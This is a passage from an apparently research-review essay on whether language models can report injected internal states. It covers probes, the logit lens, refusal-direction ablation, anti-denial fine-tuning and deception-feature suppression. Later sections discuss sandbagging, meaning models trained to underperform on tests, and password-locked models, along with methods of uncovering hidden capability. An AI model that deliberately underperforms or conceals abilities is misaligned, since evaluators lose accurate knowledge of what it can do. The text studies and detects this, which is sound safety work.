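- Two of the eight models failed to give a usable report on about 80% of trials or more. When he counted unusable reports as no evidence of a change, the d′ for the 11,216 pairs moved from 0.0039 to −0.122, so he treats neither figure as a real effect.

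GLM-4-9B reported a change on 6.7% of intervention trials and 4.5% of sham trials, but on 38% of trials with a random perturbation. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general. Without matched false questions, it could also be that the perturbations made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Either way, some changes in the model's activations do affect its reports, so the null result may not apply to other kinds of intervention.

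### Why decodable information may go unused

It isn't very surprising that a probe can detect an intervention, because the altered activations feed into every later layer and will leave some trace unless the network cancels it. A model can report a state only if the state has left a trace, but a trace may be present without affecting the model's answer.

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain a trace of the state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

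A probe trained on few examples with many activations each can succeed by chance. Ferrara's probe for Qwen had 3,584 activations per example and only 144 training examples. He therefore shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 200 times for each model. Only about 5% of these probes scored above 62.5%, and none did as well as the probe trained on the correct labels.

Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe has memorised particular items. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains how *control tasks* test for this. Researchers give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents. In an injection experiment, researchers can also test the probe on concepts it wasn't trained on.

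A probe that passes these checks may still be reading something other than the intended state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes what a model's written reasoning is about to say from what the model will conclude, since a probe can track the first without the second. Similarly, a probe that detects an injected "bread" vector may be reading a tendency to say "bread" rather than information that an injection took place.

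To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove the direction that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

If the model always answers "no", the researcher has to look for an effect on the probability of "yes". Suppose this probability is 0.3% on injected trials and 0.2% on sham trials. If removing the probe's direction lowers the injected-trial probability to 0.2%, the answer depended on the information in that direction, which supports suppressed self-report. If the probability stays at 0.3%, the probe was probably reading information that doesn't affect the answer, although networks can sometimes compensate for a removed component.

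### The logit lens and the late fall in "yes"

A model normally applies its output matrix *W* only after the last layer. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the residual stream *h* at an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = *W* · norm(*h*ℓ)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model performs before it uses *W*. The result shows which word the model would rate most likely if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the lens isn't trained to detect injections, so it can't produce a pattern by fitting the researcher's trial labels.

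Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the lens to follow the answer through the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, adding up the probabilities of several forms of "yes". They had injected the concept at layers 21 to 42, but "yes" began to rise only around layer 48. The gap between injected and sham trials was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 61 and 62. The two larger models they tested also showed a late fall.

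This looks like late suppression, in which the network computes "yes" and its last layers override it. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on injected trials where the model answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered this ratio, which is some evidence against a general push toward "yes".

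Vogel (2025), who first reported the effect in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, found that "yes" also rose from about layer 52 when there was no injection, though not as far, and that it fell in the last two layers in every condition. The evidence that Qwen detected anything is therefore the gap between injected and sham trials, not the rise and fall themselves.

Vogel also warns that the lens can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens favours some words over others until the very end of the network. This bias should affect injected and sham trials alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but it could make "yes" seem to rise and fall across layers. The apparent suppression might then be the last layers converting the activations into the form the output matrix requires.

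The signal's location makes this a little less likely, since *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failures as well established for early layers, and Qwen's signal is in the last quarter of the network. A further check is the *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output on ordinary text. If "yes" still fell late in the network under a tuned lens, a general change of format would be a less plausible explanation. With either lens, failing to find a signal would prove little, because *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on may not appear as a highly ranked word.

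Even if the logit lens is accurate here, the last layers could be raising the threshold for "yes" or removing information about the injection. Suppose that at layer 60 the odds of "yes" are 99 to 1 after an injection and 1 to 1 without one. If the last layers subtract 10 from the logit of "yes" on every trial, the probabilities become about 0.45% and 0.0045%. The model will nearly always say "no", but "yes" is still about 100 times more likely after an injection. Under the plain prompt, Qwen's final probabilities of "yes" were 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. If the gap at layer 60 was similar to the one in this example, the last layers removed most of it.

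A habit of denial also doesn't easily explain why information about the concept fell, because in that test the model chose a number from a list, and a bias against answering "yes" shouldn't make it worse at choosing the right number. The last layers may weaken anything the model could say about an injection, or they may change answers in ways unrelated to self-report.

There is evidence that late suppression can happen without any training in denial. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, such as the p's in "apple". Probes on most layers recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time, but the models' answers were close to random guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, which overwhelmingly answered "1", the logit lens showed that the last layer increased the wrong answer's lead over the right one by about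 17 percentage points. Base models showed the same pattern as chat models.

Datta and colleagues also found that the count was harder to read at the position where the model forms its answer than at the word itself. The models therefore seem to make errors both because some information is lost between these positions and because a simple default answer outweighs the information that remains. Qwen's denials of an injection could have the same two causes.

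Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed the last layers but didn't alter them, so they can't tell whether those layers stop a report. If disabling part of them made Qwen say "yes" after injections and still say "no" on sham trials, that would be much better evidence of suppression.

### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

Measuring the probability of "yes" in the final output avoids misreading an intermediate layer, because the model uses this probability to choose its answer. In Vogel's experiment, injecting "cat" raised this probability from 0.150% to 0.522%, though the model still answered "no". A researcher sampling answers would need about 39,000 in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.2% from 0.3%, while reading the probabilities directly takes one run of each prompt.

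If a shift like this passes the controls for a general push toward "yes", it is good evidence of suppressed self-report.

Stated confidence is also graded, and an overseer can get it without access to the network's internals. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B gave a usable answer on 94 intervention trials and 96 sham trials, and each time it said that nothing had changed. But its average confidence in that answer was lower after an intervention (0.620) than on sham trials (0.858). Confidence separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

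This was the strongest result among the eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for having selected it. The only other model with a result above chance was GLM-4-9B, whose confidence barely separated the conditions (AUROC 0.571). The trials also came from just 24 benchmark questions, each used up to four times per condition, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

Research on ordinary questions shows that a model's stated confidence can draw on an internal evaluation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia. Information about the model's confidence appeared at the line break after its answer, and the model later retrieved it to give a rating. When the researchers replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, even though the text of the question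 and answer was unchanged. The activations also helped predict differences in ratings that the probabilities of the answer's words did not explain.

Many models make little use of this kind of information when they state their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their internal signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Unchanged stated confidence after an intervention is therefore weak evidence of missing access.

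A change in confidence is stronger evidence of a withheld report than a successful probe is. Researchers train a probe to find whatever separates the two conditions, and the model may never compute anything similar. Confidence can differ between the conditions only if the model's own computation carries some effect of the intervention through to its output. Qwen denied any change, but the intervention affected its stated confidence in that denial.

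But the intervention might have made Qwen less confident about everything, and Ferrara's comparison of intervention and sham trials can't rule this out. A researcher could test this by repeating the intervention and asking for the model's confidence in an unrelated answer, ideally one it normally gives with similar confidence. If confidence dropped only on the question about its own computation, that would be good evidence that the model had relevant information and left it out of its answer.

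Even then, Qwen might be suppressing little information. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the AUROC of 0.647 for its confidence corresponds to a d′ of about 0.53, while the probe's 95.8% accuracy corresponds to about 3.5. If Qwen's yes-or-no answers used all the information in its confidence, with a neutral threshold, only about 60% would be right. Its confidence may not reflect all the information it can access, but these figures are compatible with Qwen suppressing a small amount of information while a much larger amount never reaches the answer in usable form.

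## Removing the refusal direction and trained denial

Probes and answer probabilities can suggest that a model leaves information out of its answer, but not why. One possible cause is refusal training, which teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* hypothesizes that this training also teaches the model to deny having thoughts or internal states, so it fails to report injections it has detected. If so, removing the tendency to refuse should make the model report many more injections, with few extra false alarms.

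Training on one kind of answer can change others, so refusal training may affect how a model answers a question about an injected thought, even though that question isn't a harmful request. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B. Chat training widened the average angle between the model's safety direction and its direction for attributing minds to non-human things from 100° to 110°. It also widened the angle between the safety direction and the direction for claiming consciousness from 94° to 100°. The researchers found no significant shift when they asked about the same subjects' physical traits, such as durability, instead of mental ones.

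These shifts are small, and an angle between two directions doesn't show that one affects the other. Still, they fit the idea that the model came to treat talk of minds a little like a request it should decline. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* suggests instead that denial may be a kind of sycophancy, in which training teaches a model to say what its developers want to hear. If so, removing the refusal direction might leave the denial in place.

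### Subtracting one direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones, then rescaling the result to length one to get a vector *r*.

For any activation *x*, the product *x* · *r* measures how far *x* extends along the refusal direction. Ablation subtracts that part:

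*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

If *x* · *r* is 7, for example, the researcher subtracts 7*r*. This removes the activation's component along *r* and leaves its components at right angles to *r* unchanged. Doing this at every layer prevents later layers from using the refusal direction to produce the answer.

Ablating the refusal direction also removes anything else that the model represents along that direction. The model may also have more than one way to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of prompts that call for non-compliance. If a model's denial of internal states uses a direction that the researcher hasn't removed, ablation won't reveal a suppressed report. Finding no extra detections is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to suppress.

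### Detection after ablation

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the hypothesis on Gemma3-27B with injections at strength 2.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 7.3% |
| Detection with correct naming | 4.6% | 24.1% |

The model reported almost six times as many injections. It also began to report injections that hadn't happened, but these false alarms were much less common than the new detections. The share of detections in which it named the right concept fell only slightly, from about 43% to 38%, so the extra detections were nearly as likely to include the right name as the original ones. However, an injected vector can lead the model to name the concept even when the model hasn't detected the injection.

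The size of the gain depends partly on the injection strength. The researchers used strength 2 because the ablated model became less coherent under stronger injections. The original model did much better at strength 4, detecting 38.2% of injections without false positives. Compared with that figure, the ablated model's 63.8% is an improvement of about 26 percentage points instead of 53.

The researchers repeated the test on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Here they compared the logits of "yes" and "no" instead of grading written replies, and measured the gain as the change in the detection rate minus the false positive rate. At the best combination of layer and strength, this gain ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. Averaged over layers at strength 2, it was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

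The peak figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations. Each combination also had 500 injected trials but only 10 sham trials, so a model that gave no false alarms could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The effect seems to exist in several models, but its size outside Gemma is uncertain.

As a control, the researchers ablated a random direction of matched magnitude. In most settings this left the gap between detections and false positives unchanged or smaller, which suggests that removing just any direction doesn't help. However, a random direction usually accounts for a tiny part of an activation, so removing it may change very little. If "matched magnitude" refers to the length of the direction, matching has no effect because the ablation formula cancels out that length. A harder test would remove a direction the model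 uses, such as one for formal style, and check that this disrupts the model's output as much as removing the refusal direction does.

### Did the model become more sensitive?

Ablation could have raised the detection rate by improving the model's sensitivity (d′), by lowering its threshold for saying "yes", or both. The original model had no false positives, so calculating its d′ requires replacing the false-positive rate of zero with a small nonzero value, and the result depends on the value chosen.

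Suppose the original model's true false-alarm rate was 0.5%. Its sensitivity was then

d′ = *z*(10.8%) − *z*(0.5%) = −1.24 + 2.58 = 1.34

After ablation it was

d′ = *z*(63.8%) − *z*(7.3%) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81 (after rounding)

On this assumption, sensitivity rose. If only the threshold had moved, d′ would have stayed at 1.34, and the detection rate at a 7.3% false-alarm rate would have been about 45%, which is lower than the rate the model achieved.

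If the original rate was 0.05%, the original d′ was 2.05, and a change of threshold alone would have produced a detection rate of about 73%. The model's actual detection rate was lower, so in this case its sensitivity fell.

| Assumed false-alarm rate before ablation | d′ before | Detection rate predicted if only the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 45% |
| 0.12% | 1.81 | 64% |
| 0.05% | 2.05 | 73% |

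The observed 63.8% lies between the two extremes, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether sensitivity rose. It rose if the original false-alarm rate was above about 0.12%, and fell if the rate was lower. To show with 95% confidence that the original rate was below 0.12%, researchers would need about 2,500 sham trials with no false alarms. The threshold fell under either assumption, with the criterion *c* dropping from between 1.9 and 2.3 before ablation to 0.55 afterwards.

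The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies as much on injected trials as on sham trials. It probably varies more, because Gemma detects some concepts almost every time and others never. If the standard deviation on injected trials were 1.5 instead of 1, a change of threshold alone would produce detection rates of only about 31% and 50% for the two extremes. The observed rate would then suggest that sensitivity rose in both cases. Nobody has measured this standard deviation, so 1.5 is only an illustration.

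Researchers would do better to record the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits on every trial. They could then compute how well this difference separates injected from sham trials across all possible thresholds. If the separation stayed the same after ablation, ablation would have changed only the threshold for answering "yes".

Ablation would give better evidence of suppressed self-report if it changed only the threshold for answering "yes" than if it also improved sensitivity. Sensitivity measures the information that the answer depends on. If it stayed the same, the original model's answers already depended on the information that the ablated model used, but a strict threshold turned most of them into "no". This wouldn't show that the threshold came from training the model to deny having thoughts, since general caution could have the same effect.

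A rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may have interfered with information that was already reaching the answer, or ablation may have let the model use information it couldn't use before. In the second case, the original model lacked access to that information, so the ablated model's extra detections aren't reports that the original withheld.

### What else ablation changes

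Damage to the model is one possible confound. In the Gemma test, the grader counted a detection only if the reply was coherent, so garbled replies would have lowered the detection rate. The tests on the four other models had no such safeguard, because they measured the logits for "yes" and "no", which a damaged model still produces.

Ablation can also change answers to questions that models don't refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two chat models and their ablated versions predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall. No model refused any of the 21,600 predictions. Given the same evidence, the ablated models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 for a Qwen model. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty when they had to argue against their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly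 in Gemma but rose in Qwen.

A model that has become more optimistic and less hesitant in its wording may also say "yes" on weaker evidence when asked whether it detects a thought, although predicting a rise is a different task. Fafuła also had to discard the results from one ablated model and run it again, because the version he had downloaded came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions. Researchers who compare a model with a ready-made ablated version should therefore check that both receive the same tokens.

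A more serious confound is that ablation may increase a model's tendency to make claims about minds in general. Kim and colleagues removed the refusal direction from three small Llama and Gemma models and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds.

| Subject | Original models | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 |
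| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 (not a significant change) |

The models also gave answers that expressed more belief in God and the supernatural. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and of reasoning about other people's beliefs didn't change significantly, so ablation hadn't simply damaged the models.

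A model can't learn whether the ocean has a mind by accessing its own activations, so the rise in its ratings of natural objects must come from something other than uncovered self-knowledge. Whatever caused that rise could also explain the rise in its ratings of itself. Those ratings didn't differ significantly from its ratings of chatbots in general, before or after ablation. So when a model starts to claim an inner life after ablation, this shows that training had been holding back the claim, but not that the model had any information to support it.

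Kim and colleagues raised the models' self-ratings further, to 7.04, by adding a vector for claiming consciousness. As Šekrst points out, they computed that vector from the difference between affirming and denying consciousness. Adding it shows that the answer depends on the model's preparation to give it, not on any state the answer describes.

The injection experiment improves on these questionnaires by including sham trials. If Gemma's extra claims after ablation had nothing to do with the injections, false alarms should have risen about as much as detections, and they rose far less. But sham trials can't reveal a willingness to make such claims that appears only when ablation and injection are combined. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, injection alone made unmodified models more willing to accept false claims, and ablation might strengthen this tendency.

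To check, researchers would have to ask the ablated model matched questions whose correct answer is "no" during an injection, such as whether it can feel its hands. If it said "yes" to these questions on 40% of injected trials, its d′ measured against them would be only about 0.6. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends testing for unusual claims whenever researchers use a method that boosts introspective reports.

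The last confound is that the ablated model may detect injections by a different route from the original model. The "gate" features that favour "no" by default remained after ablation, but some of the features that carry evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection. The researchers suggest that ablation may have opened channels that the original model didn't use. To the extent that it did, the new detections overstate what the original model had available.

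Gemma doesn't seem to miss concepts just because their vectors point towards refusal. The main axis along which the 500 concept vectors differ closely matches the difference between concepts that Gemma detects and concepts that it misses, and this axis is almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). Ablation must therefore be affecting how the model processes the injection or forms its answer.

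Researchers could narrow the possibilities by removing the refusal direction only in the last few layers, and only at the position where the model forms its answer. The earlier layers would then work exactly as in the original model, so if detection still rose, the information must already have reached that position. The last layers might still use it in a new way, but the test would rule out new channels in the rest of the network.

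### Training a model to affirm internal states

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested the hypothesis by training models against denial. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train low-rank adapters on finished chat models. They compared several sets of about 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. None of the four sets in the table was about detecting injected concepts.

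| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Effect on detection in five models |
|---|---|---|
| Says in the first person that it has internal states | Gives the standard denial | Better in four models, with few false alarms |
| Claims a functional counterpart to a human state | Stresses that an AI is unlike humans | Better in all five, with few false alarms |
| Expresses emotion | Uses a flat, competent tone | More claims of detection, but far more false alarms |
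| Uses tentative wording | Uses firm wording | No effect |

These results are for injections at strength 2. As with ablation, the gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen and smallest in OLMo. The researchers also trained on randomly chosen pairs from an ordinary preference dataset to check whether any preference training would have the same effect. Of the five sets, the two that affirmed internal states gave the most consistent improvements.

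The comparison with emotional style shows how an apparent success could be misleading. A model that has learned to express surprise and delight says "yes" more often on injected trials, but also on sham trials. The result for tentative wording counts against the explanation that the original "no" merely reflects overconfidence, since training the model to hedge should then have helped. That training didn't favour either answer, because the rejected replies included both firm affirmations and firm denials.

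The pairs didn't show which trials contained an injection, so the model can't have learned to detect injections by memorising labelled examples. This makes it more likely that the training removed an obstacle to reporting. But a model trained to affirm internal states might also say "yes" to false questions about itself during an injection, so this test also needs the control with matched false questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't reproduce the effect and often made models claim detections indiscriminately.

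A large gain in detection with no observed rise in false alarms may come from a lower reporting threshold rather than greater sensitivity. Suppose training raised a model's false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. In 100 sham trials, either rate would usually produce no false alarms. Yet if the model's sensitivity (d′) stayed at 2.05, its detection rate would rise from 11% to 30%.

Weakening a denial doesn't always reveal accurate information. Ferrara found that an adapter trained to stop a model from denying feelings changed the model's answers in every condition, including sham trials, but never revealed the pain he had injected. Leaving out the chat template can also weaken trained self-descriptions. Šekrst found that without it, the small OLMo 2 model largely reverted to its base model's behaviour. However, Gemma detected fewer injections without its chat formatting. The comparison is loose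 because the models differ, but it suggests that chat training may support the ability to report injections as well as teach denial.

### Suppressing features linked to deception

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tried to elicit a different kind of report. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.3 70B, they picked out features that appeared to relate to deception and role-play.

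The researchers told the model to focus on its own act of focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of the selected features at once. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16% with them amplified.

If claims of consciousness were role-play, one might expect suppressing role-play features to reduce those claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing its denials. As further evidence, they report that the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They conclude that the features may affect honesty in general.

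This experiment has no ground truth, which limits the analogy with refusal ablation. It has no equivalent of sham trials, where researchers know the right answer is "no", so they can't calculate a false-alarm rate or a sensitivity. A rise from 16% to 96% could mean that a true report is no longer suppressed, or that a false claim has become more likely.

The TruthfulQA result doesn't fill this gap. It compares suppression with amplification, so much of the difference could come from amplification making the answers worse. Even if suppression made the model more accurate about common misconceptions, it might still lack accurate information about its own consciousness and sincerely repeat something false that it learned from human writing.

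Berg and colleagues considered whether suppressing the features had relaxed the model's safety training. They found little or no systematic change in its willingness to produce violent, toxic or other disallowed content, which counts against a general loosening of that training. Neither suppressing nor amplifying the features produced any claims of experience after three control prompts: one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no introductory task.

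The researchers interpret this as evidence that the effect is specific to self-referential processing. But it also complicates the role-play explanation. If these features maintained a false denial, suppressing them should have weakened the denial after the other prompts too. It didn't, so the self-referential prompt must contribute something, possibly a way of talking about experience that the model learned from human writers.

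Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play. In that case, the role-play features wouldn't be involved in its claims of experience. Šekrst considers this the likelier explanation. Berg and colleagues also say they can't rule out partial unlearning of the model's training.

Concept injection could supply the missing ground truth. Researchers would suppress the same features and ask Llama about injected concepts, with sham trials and matched false questions as controls. If suppression led Llama to detect more injections without also making it answer "yes" more often in the controls, that would be evidence that the features had kept available information out of its answers. It would not show whether Llama's claims of consciousness are true.

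## Small fine-tunes: drawing out an ability or teaching it

Instead of removing whatever might block a report, researchers can train a model on examples of correct reports. This often works, and its success can seem to show that the model was able to report its state all along. The argument has four steps:

1. The fine-tuning was small: it used few examples or changed few numbers.
2. Afterwards, the model reported its state accurately.
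3. So small a change could not have built the ability to do this.
4. The model therefore already had the ability, and training only drew it out.

Sham trials and matched false questions can show whether the reports are accurate. It is harder to establish whether a small amount of training can build a new ability. If it can, a model that reports accurately after training may still have lacked self-access before it.

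### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

The argument is easiest to test when researchers have given a model a skill and then hidden it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The models still performed well with the password, which showed that they had kept the skill. The researchers then fine-tuned them on good solutions, without the password, and measured how much of the skill came back.

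On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

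Some of the recovered skill can't have come from the demonstrations. After training on solutions by Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B. They even improved slightly on two of the four tasks after training on answers from the weak model they had learned to imitate.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) suggests why a skill can come back so quickly. In its experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few more training steps on a relevant task revived the hidden capability. If a habit of denying internal states is a wrapper around working self-access, a little training should get past it.

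However, models with no suppressed ability can also improve quickly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, including two trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. Training on one correct transcript from a test was enough to restore the hidden performance on that test. But one of the three other models also gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the second team still wrongly suspected it. Even with this method, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

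Two results suggest that a single example can do more than reveal a hidden skill. At tic-tac-toe, one demonstration raised most models to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. On a hacking test, one of the underperforming models gained about 35 points, although the password raised its score by only 13. Training had either taught it something or drawn out skill that the password did not.

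Some methods restore performance without showing the model any correct answers, so they can't teach it the task. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to each model's weights at many strengths and recorded its best score. Normal models improved by at most about 14%, while a password-locked DeepSeek model did about five times better on school mathematics problems, though with a wide margin of error.

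Large gains on multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence that noise has drawn out an ability. Tice and colleagues instructed some models to answer such questions wrongly, and a model that gets 5% of four-option questions right would get 25% by guessing. Noise also worked poorly on the models in the auditing game, where Taylor and colleagues found that it raised the best score by an average of 9% on tests where a model was underperforming and 4% on tests where it wasn't.

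In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead disabled selected attention heads, which move information between token positions. They chose the heads whose activity became least connected to that of related heads when they prompted the model to underperform. In four models, disabling these heads restored more of the suppressed performance than disabling randomly chosen heads on average, and it lowered normal accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

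To choose the heads, the researchers needed the same model in an honest and an underperforming condition. A similar experiment on self-report would need a prompt that makes the model report accurately. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B might be suitable, because it detected injections much better when given a text about introspection.

Hidden task skill is an imperfect guide to hidden self-access. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a locked model has the skill, but they have no equivalent check for self-access. They also hid the skill with a fairly brief fine-tune. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. They note that they specially trained their models in the hidden skills, which may make these easier to bring out than naturally hidden skills. While pre-training gives a model plenty of practice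 at programming, it gives no practice at reporting a vector that someone has added to the model's residual stream.

Without the password, a locked model imitates a weaker model and may never work out the correct answer. In that case, fine-tuning restores a skill the model wasn't using rather than revealing an answer it had computed but withheld. A successful fine-tune on self-report, like a successful prompt, may therefore reveal an unused ability to self-report rather than a report the model was suppressing.

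### One vector, the same on every trial

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an unusually small fine-tune of Gemma3-27B. The researchers trained a single *bias vector*, which the model adds to the output of one layer on every trial. They used 400 concepts, with ten injected and ten sham trials for each. They trained the model to report an injected thought and name the concept on injected trials, and to deny having an injected thought on sham trials. They then tested it on 100 other concepts.

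At the best layer, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, with no false positives. The rate of detection with correct naming rose by 54.7 points, and forced identification rose by 21.9 points.

The researchers interpret this as amplification of an existing ability. The vector improved detection when they added it at any of a wide range of layers, which suggests that the intervention can be fairly general. It also helped when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector. Detection varied with the injection layer in much the same way with and without the vector, as one would expect if the vector strengthened an existing mechanism.

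The form of the vector also supports this interpretation. The vector is the same on injected and sham trials, so it contains no information about which kind of trial it is. Any ability to tell them apart must come from the original weights. In this respect the vector is more like a well-chosen prompt than a new connection in the network.

Even so, adding a constant can make information usable that wasn't before. For example, suppose a feature outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. If its input is 1 on sham trials and 3 on injected trials, it outputs zero on both, so later layers can't use it to distinguish them. Adding a constant of 4 changes the inputs to 5 and 7 and the outputs to 0 and 2. The weights are the same, but the difference between the trials now reaches later layers. If this feature was the only route to the answer, the constant gave the model access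 it had lacked.

A lower reporting threshold probably can't account for the whole gain. Suppose the vector raised detection from 20% to 94.7% and the false-alarm rate afterwards was 1%. If only the threshold had moved, the original false-alarm rate would have been about one in a million. A model could have a threshold that strict, but it is more likely that the vector improved its sensitivity as well as overcoming any reluctance to say "yes".

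The researchers' own analysis also suggests that the vector changed how the model detects injections. Normally, the most important feature is a gate in layer 45 that promotes "no" until evidence of an injection turns the gate down. With the vector added, this gate mattered much less, and features in layers 58 to 61 that had previously played no visible part contributed to the answer. The pattern held for all 28 concepts they examined, and they describe it as consistent with bypassing the gate.

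The vector also pushes the model toward answering "yes" in general. That push alone should have produced false alarms, but there were none, so other parts of the network must still have been separating injected from sham trials. Gemma therefore seems to have had computations that could do this but made little use of them. This is better evidence that the model left an ability largely unused than that it prepared a report and then suppressed it.

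The benefit was also specific to injections. When Gemma had to recognise replies that the researchers had written for it, the vector lowered its success rate from 36.3% to 16.1%. On MMLU questions where a hint had changed its answer, Gemma mentioned the hint 21.5% of the time with the vector and 37.5% without it. The vector also made its replies about half as long. The researchers attribute these side effects to the short, assertive sentences in the training data.

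### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models on 500 concepts using low-rank adapters, which change how a model responds to its activations. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept for the model to name. The other half had no injection, a random vector of the same length, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The table shows results for five of the models on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data.

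| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. Neither the low rates before training nor the success afterwards shows whether the models had access before training, since a strict threshold would also produce low rates and training an adapter can create a new detector.

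The simplest possible adapter shows how. It changes the output of a weight matrix *W* from *Wh* to

*Wh* + *b*(*a* · *h*)

where *h* is the matrix's input and *a* and *b* are lists of trained numbers. The adapter measures how far *h* points along *a* and adds a proportional amount of *b*. If injected trials tend to point along *a*, and *b* makes "yes" more likely, the adapter has connected the state to the answer. With 4,096 dimensions, this takes only 8,192 numbers. The adapter for Llama 3 8B had about 84 million, or 1% of the size of the model. So it isn't true in general that a small change can't build the ability.

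Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable for a similar reason. If normal activations vary around an average μ along bell curves, the best way to detect a known vector *v* is to compute

*s* = *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)

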